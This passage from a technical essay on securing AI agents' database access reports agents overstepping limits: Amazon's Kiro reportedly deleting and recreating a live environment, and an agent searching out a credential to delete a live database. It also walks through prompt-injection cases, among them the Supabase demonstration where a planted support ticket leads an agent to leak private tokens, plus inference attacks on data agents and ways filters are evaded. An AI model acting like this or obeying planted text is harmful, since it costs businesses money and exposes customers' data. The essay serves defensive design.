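A disputed incident at Amazon Web Services raises the same question about permissions. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that a system used by customers was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. According to The Standard's account of that report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the company's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as human operators and could make changes without prior review.

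Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The service, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they are spending. Amazon told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". It has since required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

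The Financial Times also reported a second outage. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But in an earlier statement, reported by The Decoder, the company said only that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, so something may have gone wrong elsewhere in the company.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible, because an agent can choose a bad action and a role can be broad enough to allow it. Amazon does not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's account does not rule out that an engineer's role had too many permissions. Amazon is right that the access controls should have prevented the deletion, whoever or whatever attempted it. Its comparison with other tools is less convincing. Most developer tools delete an environment only when an engineer tells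 them to, so broad permissions are riskier for a tool that chooses its own actions.

The order Yegge recalled would not have helped here, because it did not limit what an engineer could do to a live system with their own credentials.

### Boundaries designed against mistakes

Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish between protection and features that only prevent mistakes. They warn against claiming that such features provide any security, since the features may be just strong enough that anyone who gets past them probably meant to. Many internal boundaries only prevent mistakes. Human callers are unlikely to cause an accident with a password in an obscure folder or an undocumented administrative API, because they would have to go looking for it.

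The PocketOS agent apparently deleted the live database by mistake, but it did so with a credential it had searched for, as an intruder would. The old assumption that an accidental caller will not look for a way around restrictions does not hold for agents that keep working on a problem after meeting an obstacle.

Recent models can also get through much stronger boundaries. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, that no people were defending the network, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

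The institute had instructed the models to break in, so the result shows what they can do, not how often an agent would try it while handling refunds. Still, a shop should not rely on a route being hard to find or awkward to use. If an agent can reach the database over the network, the shop should assume that a strong model could find a way in if an attacker misled it or if it tried too hard to finish its task.

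Most agents will not need that much skill if they can find exposed credentials. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. The shop's first job is therefore to remove old passwords and tokens from every place an agent can read, and its second is to block the agent's network connections to everything except the gateway.

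## Rate limits, approvals and undo

Even when the gateway is the only way to reach the shop's data, an agent that goes wrong can make one valid `refund_order` request after another. To limit the total loss, the shop has to restrict how fast refunds go out, leave itself time to undo them, or have a person approve some of them first.

### How much goes out before somebody notices

Suppose the shop's agents share a quota of 100 refunds an hour, and staff take three hours to notice a fault and switch off the agent responsible. In that time, 300 refunds get through. The loss is

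r × T × v

where r is the quota, T is the number of hours until somebody stops the agent, and v is the average refund. Here it comes to 100 × 3 × $60 = $18,000. If the gateway also blocks refunds above $500, the 300 refunds cannot cost more than $150,000. An agent that picks orders more or less at random will end up near the lower figure. An attacker who steers it towards expensive orders could approach the higher one, if the shop has sold enough of them.

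The loss grows in proportion to the time it takes to stop the agent:

| Time until the shop stops the agent | Refunds | Loss at $60 each | Loss at $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 | $6,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 hours | 300 | $18,000 | $150,000 |
| 12 hours | 1,200 | $72,000 | $600,000 |
| 63 hours (Friday 6 pm to Monday 9 am) | 6,300 | $378,000 | $3,150,000 |

Without a quota, a fast caller could refund every order in minutes, and noticing within an hour would make no difference.

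The quota has to cover all the agents together. If each of ten agents had its own allowance of 100, a fault in the model they share could produce 1,000 refunds an hour. How the shop counts an hour also matters. If the count restarts on the hour, a fault that lasts from 10:59 to 13:58 spans four counting periods, so 400 refunds can get through in just under three hours. The shop can avoid this if, at each request, it counts the refunds made in the previous 60 minutes.

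The shop's quota protects money, unlike the quotas Yegge recalls at Amazon, so the right level depends on how many refunds the shop normally makes, which may be far fewer than its servers can handle. Even a well-chosen quota misses slow faults. An agent that makes five wrong refunds an hour for 60 days stays far below the limit and costs the shop $432,000, more than the runaway weekend in the table. The shop would find that fault only by comparing its refunds with other records, such as the warehouse's list of returned parcels.

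A spending cap directly limits how much money a fault can lose. With a cap of $10,000 a day on all agents' refunds, the three-hour fault costs at most $10,000. The weekend fault spans four calendar days, so it costs at most $40,000. The service has to lock the day's total, as it does the order's row, and update it in the same transaction as the refund. But a faulty agent can use up the day's money by mid-morning, and customers with genuine claims then have to wait for an employee.

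### Reversing a refund

In these figures, a refund counts as lost as soon as the agent requests it, but this shop's payment program sends the money at night. If the program runs at midnight and an agent requests refunds by mistake from 9 am to noon, staff can correct the orders table that afternoon and the shop loses nothing. If the same fault lasts from 10 pm to 1 am, the program sends the first two hours of refunds at midnight and the shop loses $12,000.

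The shop could make this less a matter of luck by holding every refund for a fixed time before paying it. With a hold of h hours, the loss is zero if T is no longer than h, and otherwise

r × (T − h) × v

A 24-hour hold prevents any loss from a 12-hour fault and cuts the loss from the weekend fault from $378,000 to $234,000. A 72-hour hold would prevent the weekend loss too, but every honest customer would wait three days longer for their money. After payment, the shop can only ask for the money back. If it recovers half, the $18,000 loss falls to $9,000, plus the cost of writing to 300 customers.

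Staff also need to know which refunds to reverse. The orders table holds one total per order and does not show who added what, so staff have to use the service's log of callers, orders and amounts. They should reverse the refunds through a `cancel_refund` operation with its own checks.

### Soft delete and backups

Deletions need a different kind of undo. With soft delete, a service marks data as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a set time. If the shop had a `delete_order` operation, it could fill in a `deleted_at` column and leave the row in place. Other operations would ignore marked rows, and a separate job would permanently remove them after 30 days. Until then, an employee could undo a deletion by clearing the row's `deleted_at` value. Railway's 48-hour delay works on the same principle. The agent must not have access to the job that permanently removes rows or to the setting that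 controls its delay.

Soft delete does not help when a caller overwrites data. If an agent replaces a customer's address with a wrong one, the old address is gone unless the service kept it. For values that matter, the service can add a new row for each change instead of replacing the old value, which also gives staff a history to check. This takes more storage, makes queries more complicated, and leaves private data in the database after the customer thinks it is gone.

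A backup kept under a separate account protects against both kinds of damage. If the shop copies the database at midnight and an agent wrecks it at 3 pm, restoring the copy loses 15 hours of orders. Many database systems, including PostgreSQL, can also save a continuous log of changes, which lets staff restore the data to a moment just before the damage. The shop has to keep its copies for longer than a fault can go unnoticed. If it keeps them for 30 days and discovers the slow refund fault after 60, every remaining copy contains wrong refunds.

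Restoring a backup also reverses only changes to the database. Suppose the shop restores last week's copy after the payment program has paid out $18,000 in wrong refunds. The money is still gone, and the orders table now shows those orders as not refunded, so `refund_order` would allow the same customers a second refund. Before reopening the service, staff would have to re-enter the refunds from the bank's records.

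### Staged changes and Amazon's outages of March 2026

Some legitimate jobs have to change many rows. If the shop has to refund 4,000 orders for a faulty lamp at $60 each, the job will pay out $240,000. The shop can run it in stages, starting with 40 orders, and have somebody check the results before refunding the next 400. If the programmer selected the wrong orders, the first stage wrongly pays out $2,400. Software companies release new versions in stages for the same reason.

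Events at Amazon show how much damage a single mistake can do when it spreads too far. Its online shop had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). In one of them, on 5 March, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector (Fortune, 2026). *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, in The Safety Mag, cites a report that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders that day.

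The Financial Times and CNBC obtained internal documents about the outages. A paper for a weekly meeting on retail technology originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the phrase before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The documents also mentioned a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected a lot at once. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's infrastructure, told staff that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* also reports that the internal documents blamed a lack of protective mechanisms.

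Treadwell's remedy was "controlled friction", temporary rules that made it harder to change the most important parts of the shop. The rules were to last 90 days and covered about 335 "Tier-1 systems" that can directly affect customers, according to a Business Insider report cited in Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*. heise online, citing the Financial Times, adds that experienced staff would have to review AI-assisted changes.

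Amazon disputes much of this. It says in its published reply that only one of the incidents, the one it blamed on advice from an old wiki page, involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. It also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's reply covers roughly one week of outages, while the deleted phrase described a pattern over several months. A rule that slows down every change to an important system also doesn't single out engineers who use AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether the phrase was deleted to correct an error or to hide an embarrassment. But Amazon itself says its systems let one team's error have "broader impact than it should have", and staged changes address that problem whether a person or software made the error.

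### Google's safe proxies

In a case study, Google describes the Tool Proxy, one of the safe proxies between its engineers and its live systems. Engineers do most administrative work by typing commands, and some of these can switch off a server. To stop a running program through the proxy, an engineer goes through these steps:

1. The engineer types the usual command with the proxy's name and address in front of it, which sends the request to the proxy instead of the server.
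2. The proxy records the request in a log, along with every check that follows.
3. It checks a policy to see whether the engineer belongs to the group of administrators.
4. Because the command is a sensitive one, the proxy waits until somebody from a second group, the administrators' leads, approves it.
5. The proxy runs the command and returns the result to the engineer.

The servers accept administrative commands only from the proxy, except in an emergency. Google calls the emergency route "breakglass", after the glass over a fire alarm. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk by two Google engineers, explains how it works. If the approval system is down, an engineer can ask to act alone and give a reason, and the request should probably alert the security staff. If the proxy is down, the engineer can ask to join the group with direct access temporarily.

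Google (2024) reports that even emergency access to its most sensitive services needs a colleague's approval. The only exception is when everybody would otherwise be locked out. Google stores the keys for that situation offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records everything anyone does with them.

The policy in the Tool Proxy example contains the line `any_command = true`, so an administrator may use any command of the tool, which controls the programs running on Google's servers. The proxy does not check whether a command is sensible. Safety depends on the approver, who has to read the command, and on the log, which can be reviewed afterwards. The equivalent in the shop would be `run_sql` with a second person's approval. In its 2024 account, Google prefers narrow APIs with few operations because they are safer and easier to audit. It uses proxies that accept arbitrary commands for teams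 that cannot know in advance what they will need.

#### The 13 percent estimate

Safe proxies are part of Zero Touch Prod, a Google project that requires every change to live systems to come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through the emergency route. Czapiński and Wolafka estimated in 2019 that the project could have prevented or mitigated about 13 percent of outages. They set criteria for which outages counted, examined a sample of Google's post-outage reports, and extrapolated the result to all of them.

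The 13 percent figure has several weaknesses. The talk doesn't give the criteria or the sample size, and it applies the figure to outages "in scope", whereas Google's case study applies it to all the outages it evaluated. People who were promoting the project judged in hindsight what it would have changed, and they did not separate outages it would have prevented from those it would only have made milder. The estimate also predates AI agents. It is still useful as a rough guide from a company with good records, and it implies that most outages would have happened anyway. Czapiński and Wolafka also say the savings were well above the cost of adopting the system, but they don't give either amount.

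They make a stronger case with arithmetic. If each of n engineers has a probability p of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1 percent, the chance is about 1.4 percent for a team of 14 and more than 75 percent for 1,400 engineers. The same formula applies to repeated requests. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 requests and sends 2,400 a day, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 21 percent each day. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but an agent's often are not, because whatever misled it once may mislead it again.

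Zero Touch Prod lets automation make changes without a person. Czapiński and Wolafka accept that automation also makes mistakes, but argue that a team has to fix each one only once, while people join and leave all the time. Their argument holds for a reviewed script but not for an agent, so the shop should make its agents go through the proxy, as Google does with its engineers.

#### Drawbacks

Google lists several disadvantages of its proxies. They cost money to run and maintain. If a proxy or anything it depends on fails, nobody can do the work that goes through it, so Google runs several copies. The access policies can contain mistakes, which Google tries to reduce with templates and secure defaults. An attacker who took over a proxy would be in a powerful position, so the proxy passes on each caller's identity and acts with the caller's rights instead of its own. This is also the remedy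 for a confused deputy. Engineers may resent losing direct access, and Google relies partly on the emergency route to win them over.

### Whether people read what they approve

A second person's approval adds little protection if that person clicks "approve" without reading. The best evidence comes from programming agents, which ask users for permission before running commands. Users of one such agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate alone is weak evidence of careless approval. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from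 about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check by a model, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, because they were working in a test environment. Real users might be more careful, but other evidence suggests many aren't. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of damage. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do.

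Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, predicts the same decline in people who approve agents' actions all day. He says they will do a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Hembree points out that Amazon sells agents and would sell more if customers did not have to check every action, but the experiment supports Brandwine's description.

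#### Showing the consequences

Even an attentive reviewer may approve a harmful request, because the request may not contain the information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

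Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. Volunteers approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests when shown a conventional short description, 32.5 percent when shown the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2 percent when the same facts were rearranged around a statement of what the action would do. The extra information fairly clearly helped, but the rearrangement may not have, since the 95 percent interval for its effect runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they were probably more alert than a real reviewer because they saw far more unsafe requests.

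The shop has a smaller version of the invoice problem. An agent that may refund up to $500 could ask for five refunds of $400 on a $2,000 sofa, and each would look reasonable on its own. The approval screen should therefore show the order's price, the refunds so far, whether the parcel has come back and whether the shop can still reverse the payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, also recommends making clear whether an action can be undone, and letting reviewers reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If an employee turns down a $400 refund and the agent then asks for two of $200, the employee should not have to refuse each one separately.

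#### Rules written in advance

People could instead set permissions once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who were not professional programmers. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group wrote rules choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

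This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action separately. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent made a request, and they then usually approved it. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. An "ask" rule therefore leaves the shop as dependent on its reviewers' attention as before.

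#### Choosing what a person should see

Approving every refund would also take the shop's employees a lot of time. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the best display. At that rate, reviewing 100 refunds an hour would take 55 minutes of every hour. Nearly all of the requests would be correct, and Brandwine says people are bad at that kind of checking.

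Approval works better for a few important decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. AWS's customer guidance page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises using fixed rules to sort actions by risk and sending only the riskier ones to a person.

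The shop might let agents refund up to $100 on a returned parcel without approval, within the quota and the daily cap, and require an employee's approval for anything larger. If one refund in 20 is above $100, that employee sees five requests an hour and can take several minutes over each. AWS also advises setting a time limit on every approval request and normally blocking the action if nobody answers. A customer who asks for a $400 refund at midnight would have to wait until an employee arrives in the morning.

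## Private data and hostile text in query results

The shop can cancel a wrong refund before the payment program runs, and it can restore a deleted order from a backup. Neither remedy works for a wrongful disclosure. If an agent sends a customer's home address to a stranger, changing the shop's database won't remove the stranger's copy.

Limiting requests also protects less when the agent is reading data. A hundred refund requests can issue at most a hundred refunds, but one SELECT can return the names and addresses from all 200,000 orders. The shop therefore also has to limit how many rows each request returns. If an operation returns at most 20 orders and the agents share a quota of 100 requests an hour, a runaway agent can read at most 2,000 orders an hour and would need at least 100 hours to copy the whole table.

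Reading also exposes the agent to prompt injection, because a valid request can return text that an outsider wrote, such as a support message or a courier's note. Instructions in that text can lead the agent to make a harmful write.

Checking the agent's final answer would not catch every leak. Data can also escape through the queries an agent issues, the values it passes to tools and the notes it saves for later sessions, according to the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026). If the shop's agent looks up a customer's address on an outside mapping service, that service receives the address even if the agent never mentions it in a reply.

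### The Supabase demonstration

In July 2025, Willison described a demonstration by General Analysis involving an imaginary business that keeps its support tickets in a Supabase database. A customer files a ticket containing instructions meant for an AI agent. Later, a developer asks the programming tool Cursor to list the latest tickets, and Cursor fetches them through Supabase's MCP server.

The agent connects under a role that bypasses row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each user may see. It reads the ticket, follows the instructions in it, and copies a private table of tokens into the ticket as a new message. The customer can then read the tokens by opening the ticket.

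The attacker doesn't need a password or a flaw in the database software. The developer had permission to read the tickets, and the agent's role had permission to read the tokens and write the message. The agent is a confused deputy because it lets the customer use the developer's authority.

### The lethal trifecta

Three weeks earlier, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had given a name to the combination that makes such thefts possible. An agent is open to them if it has all three of these:

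- access to private data;
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written;
- a way to send data out.

The third, a way to send data out, is easy to overlook. Willison notes that an agent can pass on stolen data by loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click, because the address can contain the data. People often assemble the trifecta by accident when they connect several tools that are each harmless alone. Supabase's server supplied all three parts by itself, since the hostile text came in through the ticket table and the stolen data could leave through it too.

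Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison lists 17 cases since April 2023 in which researchers found this kind of weakness in products such as Slack, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and says the suppliers usually fixed it by blocking the route by which data could leave. Supabase's read-only mode blocks the route used in the demonstration, because the agent can no longer write to the ticket. But if the agent can also send email or fetch web pages, the data can still leave that way.

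Willison distrusts filters that try to recognise hostile text. Their makers often advertise that they catch 95 percent of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. Support tickets are free to file, so an attacker can keep trying. If each ticket independently has a 5 percent chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who files 20 has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through.

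The trifecta is a test only for data theft. An agent that reads a hostile message and can issue refunds may cost the shop money even if it has no private data to leak.

### Supabase's reply and later changes

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) is the company's formal reply. It accepts that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak, and says this is true of any supplier's database. It adds that nobody had reported a Supabase customer losing data this way.

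Supabase also denies that MCP bypasses row-level security. This is correct but does little to answer the demonstration, because row-level security rules do not restrict the role the agent was using. Supabase concedes in the same reply that the server had higher privileges in this case.

Supabase had already tried to make the model more resistant. It wrapped query results in warnings not to obey commands inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models, and experimented with using a model to spot dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and the company concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough". Its main advice was never to connect agents directly to production data, meaning the live data of a working business. This advice is sound but hardest to follow for the people who need it most. In the same reply, Supabase noted that many people who build software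 with AI have no separate test database and develop on the live one.

Supabase's restrictions on the server were still optional in 2026. Supabase recommended read-only mode and limiting the server to one project, and its dashboard generated a connection address with both settings filled in. A user who typed the plain address got neither. The agent could then write as well as read, reach every project in the organisation, and use a tool for running any SQL statement. In its documentation, Supabase uses a hostile support ticket as an example of the danger and tells developers not to give the server to their customers.

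Supabase took longer to fix its tokens. It had promised narrower ones in its 2025 reply, but until August 2026 a personal access token could do anything its owner's account could. When Supabase (2026) began testing limited tokens that month, they did not work with the MCP server, so anyone connecting an agent with a token still had to use an unlimited one. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) reports that the server began accepting limited tokens on 6 October. It now checks the token's permissions on every tool call and runs SQL read-only unless the token permits writing. Supabase did not cancel the old tokens, so customers have to replace them.

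Later that month, *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, 2026) introduced a different arrangement for a business's own customers. The business writes a tool for each action it wants to offer, and every call runs as the signed-in customer, subject to row-level security. Under it, an agent acting for the customer in the demonstration could not have read the private tokens. The arrangement would help less if the signed-in user were a staff member with access to everyone's records, because a planted message could still lead the agent to misuse that access.

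### What a narrow API changes

The shop can apply the same idea to its support agent. Suppose `get_order` returns only the item, status and delivery date, and the token limits it to the customer in the conversation. The agent's one way of writing text is `send_reply`, which goes to that customer. The difference from `run_sql` shows in each part of the trifecta:

| Part of the trifecta | Agent with `run_sql` | Agent with the narrow operations |
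|---|---|---|
| Private data | Every table its account can read | Three facts about each of one customer's orders |
| Untrusted text | The customer's message | The same message |
| Way out | Any table that outsiders can read | A reply to the same customer |

With the narrow operations, a hostile customer can at worst make the agent show them their own orders. The shop still has all three parts of the trifecta, but the disclosure is harmless because the only person who can receive the private data is the customer it belongs to.

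This holds only while the agent deals with one customer. If an employee asks an agent to answer the day's 50 tickets, one customer could write a message telling it to include another customer's order in the reply. The shop should start a new agent for each ticket, with a token for that customer alone.

The API does not prevent the problem in the second row of the table. The agent has to read a customer's message to answer it, so a customer can still persuade the agent to request a refund, promise a discount or write a false summary for staff. The refund service will reject a refund that breaks its rules, but no service checks whether a summary is true.

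### Keeping the data away from the model

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues propose the stricter principle that untrusted text should be unable to trigger any harmful action once an agent has taken it in. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so they describe six designs that meet it by giving up some of the agent's abilities.

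One case study is an agent that uses SQL databases to answer questions such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. It writes SQL to fetch the data, then Python to analyse the results and draw charts. An attacker may control the user's question or some of the stored data.

In the naive design, the agent has full access to the database and can run any Python it writes. It reads each result and decides whether to revise the query, try another table or stop. This lets people who don't know SQL explore the data. But a hostile sentence in any cell the agent reads can influence its next query or program, so an attacker may be able to steal data, change it, or run code on the company's machine.

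In the safer design, the model writes both the query and the analysis program before any data comes back. If an employee asks which products customers returned most in November, the model might write this, along with a few lines of Python to turn the counts into a chart:

```sql
SELECT product, count(*) FROM returns
WHERE returned_on BETWEEN '2026-11-01' AND '2026-11-30'
GROUP BY product;
```

Ordinary software runs the query and the program and shows the employee the chart. No model reads the results, so none can follow instructions that a customer has hidden in a product review or a reason for return.

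The drawback is that the agent cannot check whether its answer is useful. Suppose the warehouse moved its records to a new table on 1 November. The query finds no rows and the chart is empty. A naive agent would probably notice and look for the new table, but here the employee has to notice and ask again. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not measure this loss, but it could be large, since many of the queries that Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues recorded served only to find out what the tables contained.

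The user's question still reaches the model, so a hostile user can ask for harmful code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore run the Python in an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. They note that isolation doesn't prevent the analysis itself from leaking data; for example, a chart of salaries discloses salaries. They also consider asking the user to approve every data transfer, but reject this as impractical because the number of approval requests grows with every question and revision.

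A program cannot answer a complaint by counting, so a model must read the support tickets. For text that a model must read, the paper recommends a second model without tools. The shop could run such a model on each ticket separately, and ordinary code would discard any output other than "delivery", "refund" or "other". Hostile text in a ticket could still put that ticket in the wrong category, but it could not affect other tickets or call an operation.

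If the shop needs more than a category, the second model can write a longer text, such as a draft reply, which the software stores under a label like `$DRAFT`. The main model, which has the tools, can ask the software to send `$DRAFT` to the customer but never reads it. An attacker may still control what the draft says, so the second model should receive only data that this customer may see. In its reply, Supabase recommends that companies that control their whole system use CaMeL, a design that separates the two models this way.

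### Secrets that no single answer reveals

Keeping hostile text from the model does not help when the person asking is the one after the data. Suppose the shop lets managers ask for salary totals but not for anyone's salary. A manager asks for the total for the warehouse team, which is $540,000 for 12 people, and then for the total without those who joined in October, which is $492,000 for 11. Only one person joined in October, and that person earns

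$540,000 − $492,000 = $48,000

A minimum group size doesn't prevent this, because a service that refuses totals for fewer than five people would still answer both questions.

The service could remember which groups it has already reported and refuse a new one that differs from an earlier one by a single person. That catches the first trick but not a slightly longer one. Let A be the new employee, and divide the other 11 into B, with five people, and C, with six. The manager asks for three totals:

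- A and B together: $278,000
- A and C together: $310,000
- B and C together: $492,000

Adding the first two counts A twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the third leaves twice A's salary:

($278,000 + $310,000 − $492,000) ÷ 2 = $48,000

No two of these groups differ by one person. In general, each total is a linear equation whose unknowns are the salaries, and a salary is exposed as soon as some combination of the equations cancels out all the other salaries. To prevent that, the service has to check each new query against all the queries it has already answered.

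Differential privacy adds random noise to each answer, which avoids some of this bookkeeping. The noise must be large enough that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the likely answers, so it has to be about as large as a salary. An error of $50,000 is more than 9 percent of the warehouse total but would hardly matter in the payroll of a company with 10,000 employees. A manager who asks the same question many times can average the noise away, so the service still has to limit how much it answers.

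A narrow API reduces the problem. If the only operation is `team_total(team)`, a manager cannot choose the groups, and the shop can work out beforehand what the possible answers reveal when combined. The shop also has to consider changes over time. If one person joins the warehouse team in October and nobody else's pay changes, a manager can find the new person's salary by subtracting September's total from October's.

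### Tests of six data agents

An agent that writes its own queries can do this arithmetic for a user who doesn't know the method. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested both forms of the attack. The attacker either asked a series of permitted questions and combined the answers, or gave the agent a single broad goal and let it plan the questions.

These were two of 14 kinds of attack in the study. For each kind, the researchers prepared 25 attacks, using five methods on five business databases. They tried them on four open-source agents and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent, and repeated the whole set on one open-source agent, DB-GPT, with three other models. That made 3,075 tests. The success rates for the two inference attacks were:

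| Agent | Attacker asks each question | Agent plans the questions |
|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% | 4% |

Each percentage comes from 25 attempts, so 4 percent is a single success, and an attack with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail all 25 times in about one test out of 14. The study counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even if the attacker did not recover a whole record. The large differences are still informative. Changing only the model cut the first attack's success rate from 44 to 16 percent, and the commercial services did better than most of the open-source agents.

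Databricks often refused by citing a policy it had to follow, and Wang and colleagues recommend keeping such rules in the model's context throughout a session. They found that some other agents stopped following their rules after a long series of harmless requests filled the conversation with results. This attack worked in up to 64 percent of attempts on the open-source agents and 24 percent on BigQuery, but never on Databricks. Rules enforced by a service are more reliable because a long conversation can't displace them.

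The commercial services did much worse against planted text that gave false information instead of orders. In one of the study's examples, the database's own notes say to use revenue as stored, while a planted file says to multiply it by 1.5, and the agent follows the file. When the researchers planted documents that contradicted other evidence, both services gave answers at or near the attacker's figure in 80 to 88 percent of attempts. For BigQuery, the researchers supplied the documents as plain text, skipping the service's usual text extraction. A narrow API can help by returning one official revenue figure, if the agent has no reason to consult uploaded files as well.

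### Training a model to refuse

In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the model itself to recognise when it is leaking private data. Before writing any SQL, their model receives the table structure, the privacy rules in plain English, the earlier questions and the new one, and decides whether answering would break a rule. For example, a rule might forbid linking students' names to learning disabilities. A user could get round it by asking for the names of all students and then for the names of those without a learning disability, since the names missing from the second list belong to students who have one.

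Liu and colleagues had a large model generate harmful and harmless sequences of questions, with written reasoning about each, and trained two small models on them. They measured how often each model correctly judged a request safe or unsafe on two tests. SecureSQL, which came from other researchers, has 932 samples. Liu and colleagues made ShieldSQL, which has 540, including conversations of several turns.

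| Model | SecureSQL | ShieldSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 64.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 52.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training | 63.1% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.2% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6% | 79.4% |

The training clearly improved small models that a company can run on its own machines, and they did slightly better than much larger ones. But ShieldSQL came from the same process as the training data, so the trained models had an advantage on that test. On the independent test, the better of them still misjudged about one request in three. Newer models may do better, but any model that judges requests will sometimes be wrong, and an attacker can rephrase a question until it passes.

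The method also works only if the model can see the earlier questions. It can't compare the two totals if a manager asks for one on Monday and the other in a new conversation on Tuesday, or if two managers each ask for one. Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that among the protections they reviewed, only information-flow control covers leaks that build up both within and across sessions. Information-flow control attaches a label such as "payroll" to each value, gives the same label to anything computed from it, and restricts where labelled data may go.

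Labels could stop the shop's agent from emailing a salary to an outsider, no matter how the agent worked it out. They would not stop a manager who is allowed to see both totals from subtracting one from the other on paper to find a salary. To prevent that, the payroll service has to keep a single record of the totals it has released to all callers, and refuse any further total that would expose a salary.

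## Letting agents write SQL under database controls

An operation such as `team_total` is easy to protect because it can be used to answer only one question. A manager who wants to know which team worked the most overtime in November has to wait for a programmer to add another operation. The shop could instead let the agent write its own SQL and rely on the database to limit what that SQL can do.

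### The case for direct SQL

Suppose the shop wants to ask satisfied customers for reviews, so an employee asks which customers bought the lamp but never contacted support. Of the 3,000 customers who bought one, 400 have filed a support ticket, so the right answer is a list of 2,600. An agent that can query the tables needs one statement:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT o.customer_id
FROM orders o
WHERE o.product = 'lamp'
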